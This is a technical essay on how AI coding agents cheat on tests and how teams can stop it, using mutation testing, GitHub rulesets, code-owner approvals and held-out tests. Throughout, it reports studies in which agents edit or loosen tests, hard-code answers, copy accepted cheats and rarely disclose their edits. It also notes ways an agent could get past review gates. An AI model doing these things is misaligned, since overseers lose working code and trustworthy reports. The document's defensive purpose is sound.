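Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using ImpossibleBench's short problems. Most agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid instructed every agent not to change or bypass tests or write special cases for test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

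Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams during the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. In a direct comparison, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 (6%) without it. A coverage gate applies much the same rule, so developers who explain the gate to their agents may be telling them something similar.

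From the second round on, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
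| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid offers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The first is that agents may treat the label as permission. When one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code in the record was the same. The second is that agents can see a method that works in the record, which would explain why most still copied a cheat that the system had rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Blocking a bad pull request may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read it.

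Some of the effects weakened or disappeared when conditions changed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap mostly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another problem.

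In December 2026, the software developer Mawer tried to reproduce the copying in an ordinary repository, a small online-checkout library with a function that adds sales tax (*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, 2026). Two tests implied a rate of 15%, but a third expected 116 for a price of 100, so no single rate or rounding rule could satisfy all three. Some versions of the project already contained a special case for another faulty test, marked as approved in a comment. In 200 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code never wrote a special case for the third test.

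| | Vaid | Mawer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| Where the earlier cheat appeared | A record of teammates' submissions | The project's code and history |
| What it showed | How to pass the same faulty test | How someone had passed a different test |
| How acceptance appeared | An automatic label for code that passes | A note that a person had approved it |

Mawer concludes that the danger comes from a team's acceptance rules, not from old code. The experiment can't establish that, because the model used may explain the whole difference. The only Anthropic model Vaid tested didn't copy either, so the two results don't conflict. But Claude models don't always resist copying. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

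Zero cases in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and all the runs used one small project. The count also covers only special cases in the code, but an agent could have passed by changing the third test instead. Mawer also found that no agent removed the old special case in the 80 runs where it was in the code they worked on, which may matter more for maintenance.

### From impossible tasks to ordinary repositories

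Impossible tasks show what an agent will do when honest work cannot pass. They don't show how often that situation arises. If a share *q* of an agent's tasks cannot be passed honestly, the overall rate of tampering is:

*q × (rate on impossible tasks) + (1 − q) × (rate on passable tasks)*

Suppose 2% of tasks are impossible, and an agent tampers with the tests in 40% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall tampering rate is about 1.8%, and more than half of it comes from the passable tasks. A benchmark of impossible tasks measures only the 40%. The share of impossible tasks, *q*, will vary between projects and will be higher for teams with many outdated or contradictory tests.

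FrogNano's evaluation is closer to ordinary work, because its SWE-bench tasks are real issues that can be solved without cheating. Between 1.2% and 3.1% of runs contained an attempt to cheat, depending on which of the report's figures one uses. The most common method was weakening a test that the benchmark would restore. The main text says that no attempt succeeded, but the appendix describes one as effective. These are still benchmark tasks, however, and the model is far smaller than the ones most companies use.

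Counting suspicious edits in real repositories would not show how often agents cheat. In the same evaluation, simple rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs for reasons such as editing a test file or searching the project's history, but on review only 31 of those runs turned out to be cheating.

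## Gates that measure fault detection

A gate can test directly for lost fault detection, whatever the agent's reason for weakening a test. Several methods do this, and they differ widely in how much compute they need. They range from analyzing the edited tests without running them, which needs the least, to running them on many deliberately broken copies of the program, which needs the most.

### Comparing assertions

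A simple tool can match the old and new versions of each test by name, list the assertions in both and flag four kinds of edit:

- An existing test has lost an assertion.
- A looser assertion has replaced a stricter one, such as `is not None` in place of `==`.
- A new test has no assertion.
- A test has disappeared or gained a skip marker.

This tool would flag all three of the agent's earlier edits to the discount tests. It would also raise false alarms, for example when a developer moves an assertion into a helper function.

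The main weakness of this check is that a test's strength also depends on its inputs. Suppose an agent changes the order in `test_quarter`:

```diff
-    price = price_to_pay(80, "QUARTER")
-    assert price == 60
+    price = price_to_pay(160, "QUARTER")
+    assert price == 120
```

Both assertions are exact and correct, and line and branch coverage stay the same. But the suite no longer catches mutant 5, which adds the discount rate to the order total instead of multiplying the two. The correct discount on a 160-dollar order is exactly 40 dollars, and the cap reduces the mutant's much larger discount to 40 dollars too.

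*State Field Coverage* proposes a slightly deeper measure that also doesn't require running any code. The measure is the proportion of an object's stored data that the assertions inspect. In experiments that included 249,027 assertions, it correlated strongly with fault detection. It doesn't account for which inputs a test uses, so it would not detect the edit to `test_quarter`.

### Running old and new tests on old and new code

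A pull request that edits tests leaves two versions of the code and two of the tests, and a CI server can run them in every combination. The next table shows the results when the shop deliberately raises its discount cap from 40 to 50 dollars and an agent updates `test_half` correctly.

| | Old code (cap of 40) | New code (cap of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, `price == 160` | Passes | Fails |
| New test, `price == 150` | Fails | Passes |

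The informative results are those of the old test on the new code and the new test on the old code, because the old test normally passes on the old code and the gate already requires the new test to pass on the new code. Each combination of these two results has a harmless and a harmful explanation.

| Old test on new code | New test on old code | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
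| Passes | Passes | The edit only tidied the test | The edit loosened a test that wasn't failing |
| Passes | Fails | The new test checks a fix or feature that the old one didn't | The new test enforces a new fault |
| Fails | Fails | The intended behaviour changed, and the test changed with it | The new code is wrong, and the test now agrees with it |
| Fails | Passes | The old test demanded something the program never promised, such as a fixed order for an unordered list | The edit loosened the test to hide a failure |

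The third pattern is the hardest to interpret. Each of the following edits to `test_half` produces it, because the old test fails on the new code and the new test fails on the old code.

| Price under the new code | New assertion | Is the edit sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 150, as intended | `price == 150` | Yes |
| 150, as intended | `price < 160` | No, it would also accept a price of 0 |
| 140, because someone typed 60 for the cap | `price == 140` | No, it enforces the mistake |

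Charoosaei and colleagues knew which of two versions of the code was correct, so they could tell fault-revealing tests from fault-enforcing ones by running them on both. The reviewer of a pull request doesn't yet know which version is correct.

The results are easier to interpret if the pull request has a stated purpose. If it only restructures code, every old test that still applies should pass on the new code. If it fixes a bug, at least one new test should fail on the old code. A gate could enforce these rules, but someone other than the agent should decide which one applies.

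The rule for bug fixes doesn't guarantee a good test, because a test can also fail on the earlier code by calling a function that didn't exist yet. But the rule does catch some useless tests. When Leith ran tests on the earlier code, most of those that wrongly passed could not distinguish the old behaviour from the new. One commit changed the criteria for recognising a certain data structure, but the test's only sample met both the old criteria and the new ones.

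### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, proposed counting a statement only if it influences a value that an assertion checks:

*checked coverage = statements that influence a checked value ÷ all statements that could influence one*

To calculate this, a tool records one run of the test suite and then works backwards from each assertion. It finds the statement that produced the checked value, the statements that produced that statement's inputs, and the conditions that caused these statements to run. This set of statements is called a dynamic slice.

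Schuler and Zeller found a parser in the Java library Jaxen whose only test ran 83% of the parser's statements but checked none of the results, so its checked coverage was 0%. One assertion that the result was not null would have raised checked coverage to 65%, although the parser could still have returned nonsense.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Gaps in Structural Testing*, Hossain, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) compared the share of code that tests executed with the share they checked in 13 Java applications. The gap ranged from 19 to 51 percentage points and averaged 35. They also built 180 test suites with gaps of different sizes, and the suites with larger gaps tended to kill fewer mutants.

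Checked coverage is better at finding missing assertions than weak ones. In the discount example, the original tests check eight of the nine lines in the function's body. After an agent loosens `test_half`, deletes the assertion in `test_quarter` and adds a test with no assertion, checked coverage is still eight of nine. The loosened assertion, `price is not None`, depends on the same lines as the original, `price == 160`, and `test_half` alone checks every line that `test_quarter` used to check. The new test doesn't raise checked coverage, although it raises line coverage to 100%.

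Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, measured how often the code that a checked value depends on could be wrong without any test failing. Their tool, Veritas, forces the program to take the opposite branch at each decision and reruns the tests that reach it. For 19% of the branch destinations that slicing counted as checked in six Java projects, the switch made no test fail. Slicing also missed many branch destinations that the tests did protect, partly because it ignores tests that fail by crashing.

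Across all 11 projects in the study, Veritas could switch 18.2% of the covered branch destinations without a test failing. A third of the methods with full branch coverage had at least one such destination. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 cases by hand:

| Why no test failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The tests' inputs gave the same result either way | 11 |
| The switch didn't affect any result that mattered | 8 |
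| The result changed, but no assertion checked it | 2 |
| The tool had measured the case wrongly | 1 |

The sample is small, but it suggests that better inputs may matter more than stronger assertions in mature projects.

Rahman and colleagues also disabled assertions while still running the code inside them, so coverage could not change. Fault detection fell in every project. In Commons Codec, a Java library for encoding data, the tests detected 89.4% of a separate set of planted faults with assertions enabled and 26.9% with them disabled.

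Slicing is also slow. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) compared three ways of finding covered but unchecked code in 30 Java classes. A lower mutation score in the last column is better, because it means the method found code that really was poorly tested.

| Method | Median time | Median mutation score of the code it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace one statement at a time and rerun the tests | 20 seconds | 32% |
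| Dynamic slicing | 4.6 minutes | 76% |
| Repeatedly delete lines that don't affect the checked value | 99 minutes | 50% |

The fastest method, a simple form of mutation testing, also found the worst-tested code, so a team may do better to skip slicing.

### Mutation testing on changed code

A large program can have far too many mutants to test on every pull request. Google therefore limits mutation testing to the code that a developer has just changed. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, describe the process:

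1. Find the changed lines that the tests cover.
2. Create at most one mutant per line, skipping code such as log messages that few teams would test.
3. Run only the tests that reach the mutated line.
4. Show some of the surviving mutants to the author and reviewers as comments on the change.

Google's process creates mutants only of changed lines, so it finds new code with weak tests but can miss an old test that an agent has weakened. Suppose a pull request changes `delivery_fee` and also deletes the assertion in `test_quarter`, which runs `price_to_pay`. The process creates no mutants of `price_to_pay`, because none of its lines changed. To catch the deletion, the gate also has to create mutants of the code that the edited tests run.

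It should then run the old and new tests on the same mutants. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from the mutants instead of the tests. For the ten mutants of the discount function, the comparison looks like this:

| | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Killed by the original tests | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Killed after the agent's three edits | 1, 2, 3, 8, 10 |
| Lost | 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Gained | 10 |

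The list of lost mutants is more useful than the fall in the score from 80% to 50%. In a larger program, new tests elsewhere could bring the score back to 80% while the tests still missed these four faults. A reviewer can also see from the list which faults the tests no longer catch. Mutant 9, for example, adds the discount to the price instead of subtracting it.

Comparing lost mutants largely avoids the problem of mutants that behave like the original program, because neither version of the tests can kill them and so they never count as lost. The comparison also needs only the mutants that an edited or deleted test used to kill, because the other tests haven't changed.

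If the intended behaviour has changed, the old tests may fail on the new code even without a mutant. The gate can then plant the same fault in both versions of the code and run each version of the tests on its own code. When the shop raises its cap to 50 dollars, one fault might make the cap a dollar too high. The assertion `price == 160` catches this in the old code, as does `price == 150` in the new code. The looser `price < 160` would miss it in the new code, so the gate can flag an edit that looked legitimate in the cross-run. This only works for code that exists in both versions, so it is of little use for functions that the pull request has rewritten.

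The next table applies the four checks to four separate edits.

| Edit | Assertion comparison | Old and new tests on old and new code | Checked coverage | Same mutants for both suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_half` checks only that the price is not `None` | Flags it | No sign | No sign | Loses mutant 7 |
| `test_quarter` uses a 160-dollar order | No sign | No sign | No sign | Loses mutant 5 |
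| The cap is mistyped as 60, and `test_half` expects 140 | No sign | Behaviour changed | No sign | No sign |
| The shop raises the cap to 50, and `test_half` expects 150 | No sign | Behaviour changed | No sign | No sign |

The last two rows are identical, even though one edit hides a mistake and the other is correct. Telling the edits apart requires knowing what the cap should be.

### Evidence from Google and Meta

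By 2021, more than 24,000 Google developers had used its mutation testing system. In a sample of 5,000 changes, the usual method would have created a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing one mutant per line reduced this to 77, and skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7. If the tests for each mutant took 30 seconds, the computing time for the median change would fall from nearly seven hours to three and a half minutes.

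Choosing the right mutants mattered as much as reducing their number. Google's developers initially judged only 15% of the mutants they saw to be useful. Petrović and colleagues used this feedback to write more than a hundred rules about which code to skip, and the share rose to 89%. However, developers gave explicit feedback on only about 3% of the mutants they were shown, so the true share could be quite different.

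In Google's system, a surviving mutant blocks a change only if a human reviewer insists on a fix, so the system is not strictly a gate. It doesn't report a mutation score because Petrović and colleagues found that calculating one for the whole code base took too much computation, and they could not find a way to make the score useful to developers.

Meta uses mutants to generate tests. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe ACH, a tool that asks a language model to plant privacy faults similar to past ones and then to write tests that catch them. In late 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes:

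| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants that the tool judged different from the original | 4,660 |
| New tests that caught a mutant | 571 |
| New tests that a line coverage filter would have discarded | 277 |

Nearly half of ACH's new tests covered no new lines but caught a fault that the existing tests missed. Meta's earlier tool, TestGen-LLM, would have discarded them. At two review events, engineers accepted 73% of ACH's tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The tests also have to pass on the current code, so they guard against future faults but don't reveal existing ones.

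Many of ACH's mutants were equivalent, meaning that they behaved like the original code, and a quarter of all its mutants were trivially identical to that code. ACH uses a language model to find the other equivalent mutants. Of the mutants that the model labelled equivalent, 79% were, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. With simple preprocessing, these figures rose to 95% and 96%.

Mutation testing remains expensive, and people's time is often the largest expense. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) still lists computing costs among the obstacles to using it in industry. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), traditional tools create mutants cheaply, but reviewing them often takes enough effort to outweigh the saving. Mutants written by a language model are individually more expensive, but the total cost per useful fault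 can be lower.

Reviewers spend part of their effort working out why a mutant survived. Rahman and colleagues found that 53.2% of 12,822 surviving mutants never changed the path that any test took through the program, so another assertion on the same inputs could not have caught them. A tool that reports whether a mutant changed the path could keep developers from strengthening the wrong part of a test.

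The extra cost is easier to justify where a single fault could be very expensive. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) announced two mutation testing tools designed for use by agents. The security company had earlier used mutation testing to find a serious flaw in Arkis, a financial protocol, that coverage metrics had not revealed. The flaw could have let attackers drain the protocol's funds.

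### Telling agents to use better techniques

Telling the agent to do mutation testing itself might be cheaper. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), the programmer Luu tested instructions like this by having Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the Zstandard compression format in Rust. Luu compared 26 short prompts, most of which named a testing technique or tool, and four longer sets of instructions called skills. Each had 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at very high effort. Luu scored each by the share of its runs that passed every hidden test.

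No technique scored much higher than the others, and agents given no testing instructions scored well above average. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did so. They mostly wrote ordinary tests and made a few changes to the code that didn't amount to mutation testing. Agents told to write tests before the code produced twice as many tests but scored below average. A smaller experiment with the email protocol IMAP gave similar results.

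Luu's examples show how tests can look thorough and still miss faults. Zstandard can split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so the tests would pass even if the program mixed them up. Others tested whether the program read bits in the right order by using a sequence that is the same in both directions. Comparing assertions would not reveal either problem, but mutation testing would, because a mutant that swapped two streams or reversed the bits would survive these tests.

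Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking, because results vary a lot between runs. The score also measures whether the finished program was correct, not how many faults its tests could detect. The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the scores, and it suggests that teams who want mutation testing should run the tool in CI instead of relying on a prompt.

### Gaming a mutation threshold

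If a team replaced its 80% coverage threshold with an 80% mutation score threshold, agents would be under pressure to raise the new number, and they could do so without improving the tests much.

**Testing implementation details.** Petrović and colleagues describe a mutant that changes a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16. A test could kill it by checking how much memory the list reserves. But that test would also fail whenever a developer chose a better capacity, even though users would see no difference. Someone or something would have to repair the test after each false alarm, and each repair is another chance to weaken it.

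**Adding easy mutants.** Schuler and Zeller cite a study in which students' grades depended on their mutation scores. Some students added meaningless code whose mutants were easy to kill, much as one can pad a coverage figure with lines that run automatically. An agent whose tests kill 60 of 100 mutants would need to add code with 100 easy mutants to reach an 80% threshold (160 of 200).

Tests may meet a low threshold without any assertions, because many planted faults cause crashes. When Rahman and colleagues disabled every assertion in the tests for Commons CSV, a Java library for reading data files, the tests still detected 59.6% of the planted faults, enough to pass a gate set at 50%.

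If the agent decides which mutants are equivalent, meaning that they behave like the original program and so don't count, it can raise the score by dismissing mutants it failed to kill. Even an honest agent will misclassify some. Without preprocessing, about a fifth of the mutants that ACH's detector called equivalent were not.

**Enforcing faults.** An agent can kill a surviving mutant by asserting whatever the current code returns, even if the mutant is the correct program, as in the bulk discount example.

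Training on mutation scores could strengthen this last habit. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) used a reward based mainly on the mutation score to train a model to write tests. On one benchmark, the model's tests killed 49.9% of mutants, compared with 31.3% for the best earlier method of this kind, and it needed about half as many tests. But a fifth of the basic reward depended on how many tests passed on the supplied code, so a test that exposed a fault in that code would lower this part of the reward.

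A gate can create its mutants after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't prepare for particular ones. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes tests while another writes new mutants to get past them. The system found more real bugs than earlier methods. This approach makes easy mutants less of a problem, but it doesn't help with faults already in the code.

The right threshold is also unclear. Leith points out that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale, so nobody can say that 80% is safe and 60% is not. They are more useful for comparing similar test suites. A gate can make this comparison by blocking a pull request when the new tests no longer kill mutants that the old ones killed. Padding the program with easy mutants doesn't help an agent pass this gate. Some losses will be legitimate, for example when a team removes a feature or a test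 that checked an implementation detail, so a person needs to be able to approve exceptions.

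## Limiting which tests and settings an agent may change

A gate that blocks lost mutants still needs somebody to approve legitimate exceptions, and it does very little to constrain an agent that can approve its own. Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should control both a piece of work and the check on it. In accounting, for example, one employee requests a payment and another approves it. For a coverage gate, the principle means that whoever writes a change should not be the only one to alter the tests and settings used to check it.

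### Written instructions and enforced limits

A team can tell an agent not to edit tests, or it can deny the agent permission to edit them. Denying permission works whatever the agent's reasons for attempting an edit, because it doesn't rely on the agent following an instruction. Many agents in ImpossibleBench edited tests despite being told not to.

GitHub can enforce rules that a project's administrators write and group into "rulesets". Rulesets are part of the project's settings, so a pull request cannot edit them.

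The strictest arrangement makes existing tests read-only for the agent. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a rule can reject any push that changes files in a listed path, such as `tests/**/*`, and administrators can exempt chosen roles, teams or apps. GitHub applies these push rules to every branch of a private or internal repository, so the agent cannot propose a test edit even on its own branch. The agent needs its own account, because an agent that pushes with a developer's credentials also gets the developer's exemptions.

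The rule checks only the file path, so it also blocks new tests. A team could let the agent add tests in a separate folder and have a person move the good ones into the protected folder. ImpossibleBench found that making tests read-only doesn't prevent an agent from writing code just to pass them.

A less strict arrangement lets the agent propose test edits but requires an owner to approve them. A file named `CODEOWNERS` lists who owns which paths, and administrators can require an owner's approval before a merge. The online shop's file might contain these lines:

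```
/tests/        @shop/test-owners
/.coveragerc   @shop/test-owners
/.github/      @shop/test-owners
```

According to GitHub's *About code owners*, a pull request uses the `CODEOWNERS` file from the branch it will merge into. An agent therefore can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request, but it could in the next one if somebody merges the edit. The third line prevents this by giving the `CODEOWNERS` file, which is in the `.github` folder, its own owner.

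Small mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file can remove the protection. The last matching line takes precedence, so a later line that assigns `*.py` to all developers would take the Python tests away from the test owners. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax. The newer required reviewer rule avoids some of these problems because it belongs to the ruleset. According to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), administrators can use it to require a set number of approvals from particular teams when a pull request changes particular files.

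An approval is only useful if it applies to the final version. After a test owner approves a pull request, an agent could push another commit that loosens an assertion. Administrators can have GitHub cancel approvals when the pull request's diff changes, or require an approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub considers the first option safer where someone might add unapproved content to an approved pull request. Since July, administrators can also choose who may dismiss a review, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026).

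The approver may now also be an AI system. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that approvals by Copilot, its AI reviewer, can count towards the number required. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain paths. If a Copilot agent writes a change and a Copilot reviewer approves it, both may misread the requirement in the same way, even though they use separate accounts. A team that turns the option on could exclude tests and gate settings from the paths Copilot may approve.

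### Keeping the gate's settings out of the pull request

The third arrangement takes the gate's settings from the main branch, so edits in a pull request have no effect until somebody merges them. GitHub can enforce part of this. It already stores its coverage threshold outside the repository, although anyone who can edit the ruleset can turn the threshold off by setting it to 0. GitHub (2023) also lets organisations on its Enterprise Cloud plan require pull requests to pass a CI workflow from a particular branch, tag or commit before merging, so an agent can't change the required workflow by editing its own copy.

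The required workflow still runs on the pull request's files, including its coverage settings. The workflow therefore has to restore the trusted version first:

```bash
git fetch origin main
git checkout origin/main -- .coveragerc
pytest --cov=shop --cov-config=.coveragerc
```

If the pull request added a file to the exclusion list in `.coveragerc`, the second command undoes that. It doesn't undo a `# pragma: no cover` comment, because the comment is in the production code. Path rules apply to whole files and can't single out the comment, so a script has to search the changed lines for new exclusion comments.

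An agent with write permission on GitHub could report that its own coverage check had passed, because any person or integration with that permission can set the state of any status check. Administrators can prevent this by naming the app that must report the result.

### Separate pull requests and separate authors

A team can also require test edits to come in a separate pull request, so the reviewer sees a short list of test changes instead of a few lines among hundreds. GitHub's list of rules doesn't include this one, but a CI script can reject a pull request that changes both production code and existing tests.

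Separate pull requests work well when the intended behaviour stays the same, because the edited tests should pass on the old code. When the behaviour changes, neither pull request can pass by itself. If the shop raises its discount cap, for example, the old `test_half` fails on the new code and the new `test_half` fails on the old code. The team can have a person approve the test edit first, then run and merge both changes together.

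The last arrangement is to have a second person or agent write tests from the specification without seeing the new code. GitHub can restrict who edits those tests, but it cannot check whether their author saw the code. If the author is an agent, the team has to run that agent in a separate session that includes the requirement and the function's name and parameters, but not its body. Telling an agent to ignore code already in its conversation does not prevent it from using that code.

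### Approving only the edits that can weaken a test

Legitimate changes often break tests. If agents cannot edit tests, people have to make every repair, even trivial ones such as updating the name of a renamed function. Requiring approval for every edit lets agents make these repairs but adds review work. At the rate that Dipongkor and colleagues found, a team with 100 agent pull requests a week would have about 31 that edit existing tests, or roughly five hours of review at ten minutes each. Reviewers who have to approve that many routine edits may also stop reading them closely.

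One compromise is to approve additions automatically and ask for a stated reason and a person's approval only for edits that could weaken the test suite.

| Edit | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New test, with existing tests unchanged | Passes automatically |
| Updated call, with the same inputs and assertions | Passes automatically if the test still kills the same mutants |
| Changed expected value | Needs a link to the requirement and approval |
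| Loosened or removed assertion | Needs a reason and approval |
| Deleted or skipped test | Needs a reason and approval |
| New coverage exclusion or lower threshold | Needs a reason and approval |

Deletions and lost oracles were rare in the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, so this should be practical. Changed expected values are probably much more common, and automatic checks handle them worst.

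Path rules can't implement this table, because they treat every edit to a file alike. The team needs a script that compares the old and new tests, using the checks on assertions and mutants, and withholds a required status until a test owner approves. When tests and production code share a file, as they often do in Rust projects, the team needs such a script even to find the test edits.

The reason given for a change should refer to something that existed before it, such as a customer request or a decision by the product's owner. Otherwise the agent can write a plausible reason to fit the edit, like the claim of backward compatibility that a monitor accepted in ImpossibleBench.

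Approving additions automatically also has a drawback, because it lets in new tests that check nothing or that pass only when the code is faulty. A team could require at least one assertion in each new test, but the assertion could still check for the wrong result.

### Giving agents a way to report a bad test

Stricter limits leave an agent stuck when the test is wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents cheat less when they can report such a test to a person. The study used EvilGenie's nine flawed problems, in which a correct solution can still fail.

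Eight models attempted every problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. The agents had no extra help, a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer (the "escalation channel"), a written policy against cheating, or both the tool and the policy. The policy explicitly prohibited editing tests and hard-coding answers. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was correct.

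| Condition | Runs counted as cheating | Hard-coded answers only | Edited test files | Edits with a correct solution | Edits that let a wrong solution pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 | 30 | 2 |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 32 | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 12 | 23 | 18 | 3 |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

(In the remaining edits, the solution was wrong but failed anyway, or Gomez could not determine the outcome.)

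The combination reduced cheating by more than three quarters, with no detectable effect on cost or the share of problems solved. Six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. The policy worked much better against hard-coding than against test edits. With the policy alone, 23 test edits remained, so a team that wants to prevent them has good reason to enforce the limit as well as write it down.

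Of the 95 edits across the four conditions, 70 accompanied a correct solution. These agents had met the requirement but then changed, without approval, a test that would have rejected their work. In another 10 runs, the edited test let a wrong solution pass. A reviewer who saw only the passing result could not have told the two groups apart, and only 3 of the 95 runs disclosed the edit in the submitted answer.

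Edits like those 10 were no rarer with the measures in place. Two occurred with neither measure and three with both, while edits with a correct solution fell from 30 to 6. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but they provide no evidence that the measures prevented the most harmful edits. All 10 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blocking changes to the test files would have stopped them.

Reporting improved more clearly. Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs when it was the only measure and 26.4% when they also had the policy. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect, and only two came from runs in which the agent also cheated. In runs with the tool, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and code comments found the defect 38.2% of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

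Gomez also tried a short instruction against cheating in place of the full policy. Cheating fell to 16.9%, but edits to test files rose from 35 to 44, and 33 of those 44 accompanied a correct solution. The instruction defined cheating as passing without a correct, general solution, so an agent that solved the problem and then corrected a bad test may not have counted the edit as cheating. An instruction meant to protect tests should mention test edits explicitly.

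The study is limited to nine short problems, and Gomez selected the models partly because they cheated at least 8% of the time without any measures, so their starting rate is higher than that of models in general. The prompts also differed slightly between conditions. With both measures, the prompt told agents that they "must escalate rather than proceed" if the task conflicted with the policy, and that wording may explain part of the improvement. The two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits. The three OpenAI models made one, possibly because they had no text-editing tool.

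### Evidence for independent tests

Protecting a test from edits does nothing to make it stronger. Agents can't alter the tests that SWE-bench uses for grading, but wrong fixes can still pass if those tests are weak. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues. They collected 11,041 fixes by the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Then they strengthened the tests with GPT-5:

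1. Generate tests from the issue, the project's own fix and its tests.
2. Generalise any test that demands a detail specific to that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. Add tests for relevant lines that no test runs.
4. Generate plausible but wrong fixes that pass, then write tests that reject them.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the fixes, or 19.78%. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one example from Django, a fix had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes that didn't convert the password passed.

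Before the third step, the new tests rejected at least one fix in 190 of the 500 tasks. The extra coverage added in that step raised the count only to 198, while the tests against plausible wrong fixes raised it to 251. These results support choosing tests by the faults they detect once they already reach most of the relevant code.

The 19.78% is probably somewhat uncertain, because a strengthened test can reject a valid fix that differs from the project's own. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests by hand, found this problem in 53 tasks and corrected it. Without those tasks, the tests reject 1,683 fixes (15.2%). The test writer also saw the correct fix, which a reviewer of an ordinary pull request can't do. Yu and colleagues' summary of the Django request doesn't mention non-text passwords, so someone working from the summary alone might not think to test one. The fixes date from 2025 or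 earlier, so the rate may differ for current agents.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, gave the agents that wrote tests less information. They studied AtCoder, a programming contest site that accepts a solution if it passes a hidden set of tests. For each problem, agents read the statement and one correct solution, but not the hidden tests or the submissions being checked, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. The researchers then ran these inputs on 20,375 accepted submissions to 106 problems.

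Codex's tests exposed real bugs in 589 accepted submissions, or 2.9%. The researchers counted a bug only if the problem's rules allowed the input and the submission's output differed from the output that other accepted solutions agreed on. They withdrew 125 initial findings after comparing the outputs with those of more accepted solutions.

Each of the five agents found between 514 and 597 bugs, but together they found at least 906. Several agents writing tests can therefore find more bugs than one, even when their individual scores are similar. The agents' tests complemented the official tests but did not replace them. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic bugs, and the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%.

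The 2.9% applies only to the first 200 accepted submissions per problem, not to the whole site. The approach is harder to use in an ordinary project. Xie and colleagues could determine the right output by comparing many accepted solutions to the same problem. A company normally has only one version of its discount function, so the expected prices have to come from the requirement.

### How held-out tests lose their value

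A held-out test is one that the coding agent cannot read. The team can store it in another repository and run it on the finished change, so the agent cannot edit it or copy its expected result. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) similarly judges agents using tests and records outside their reach.

Feedback gradually removes this advantage. If CI prints "expected 150, got 140" in a log that the agent can read, the agent learns the expected result for that input and can write a special case for it, just as it could with a visible test.

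A plain "pass" or "fail" reveals less, but the agent can still retry until something passes. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the held-out tests, the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an honest agent may find the correct solution along the way. Still, a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, even if the agent never tried to cheat.

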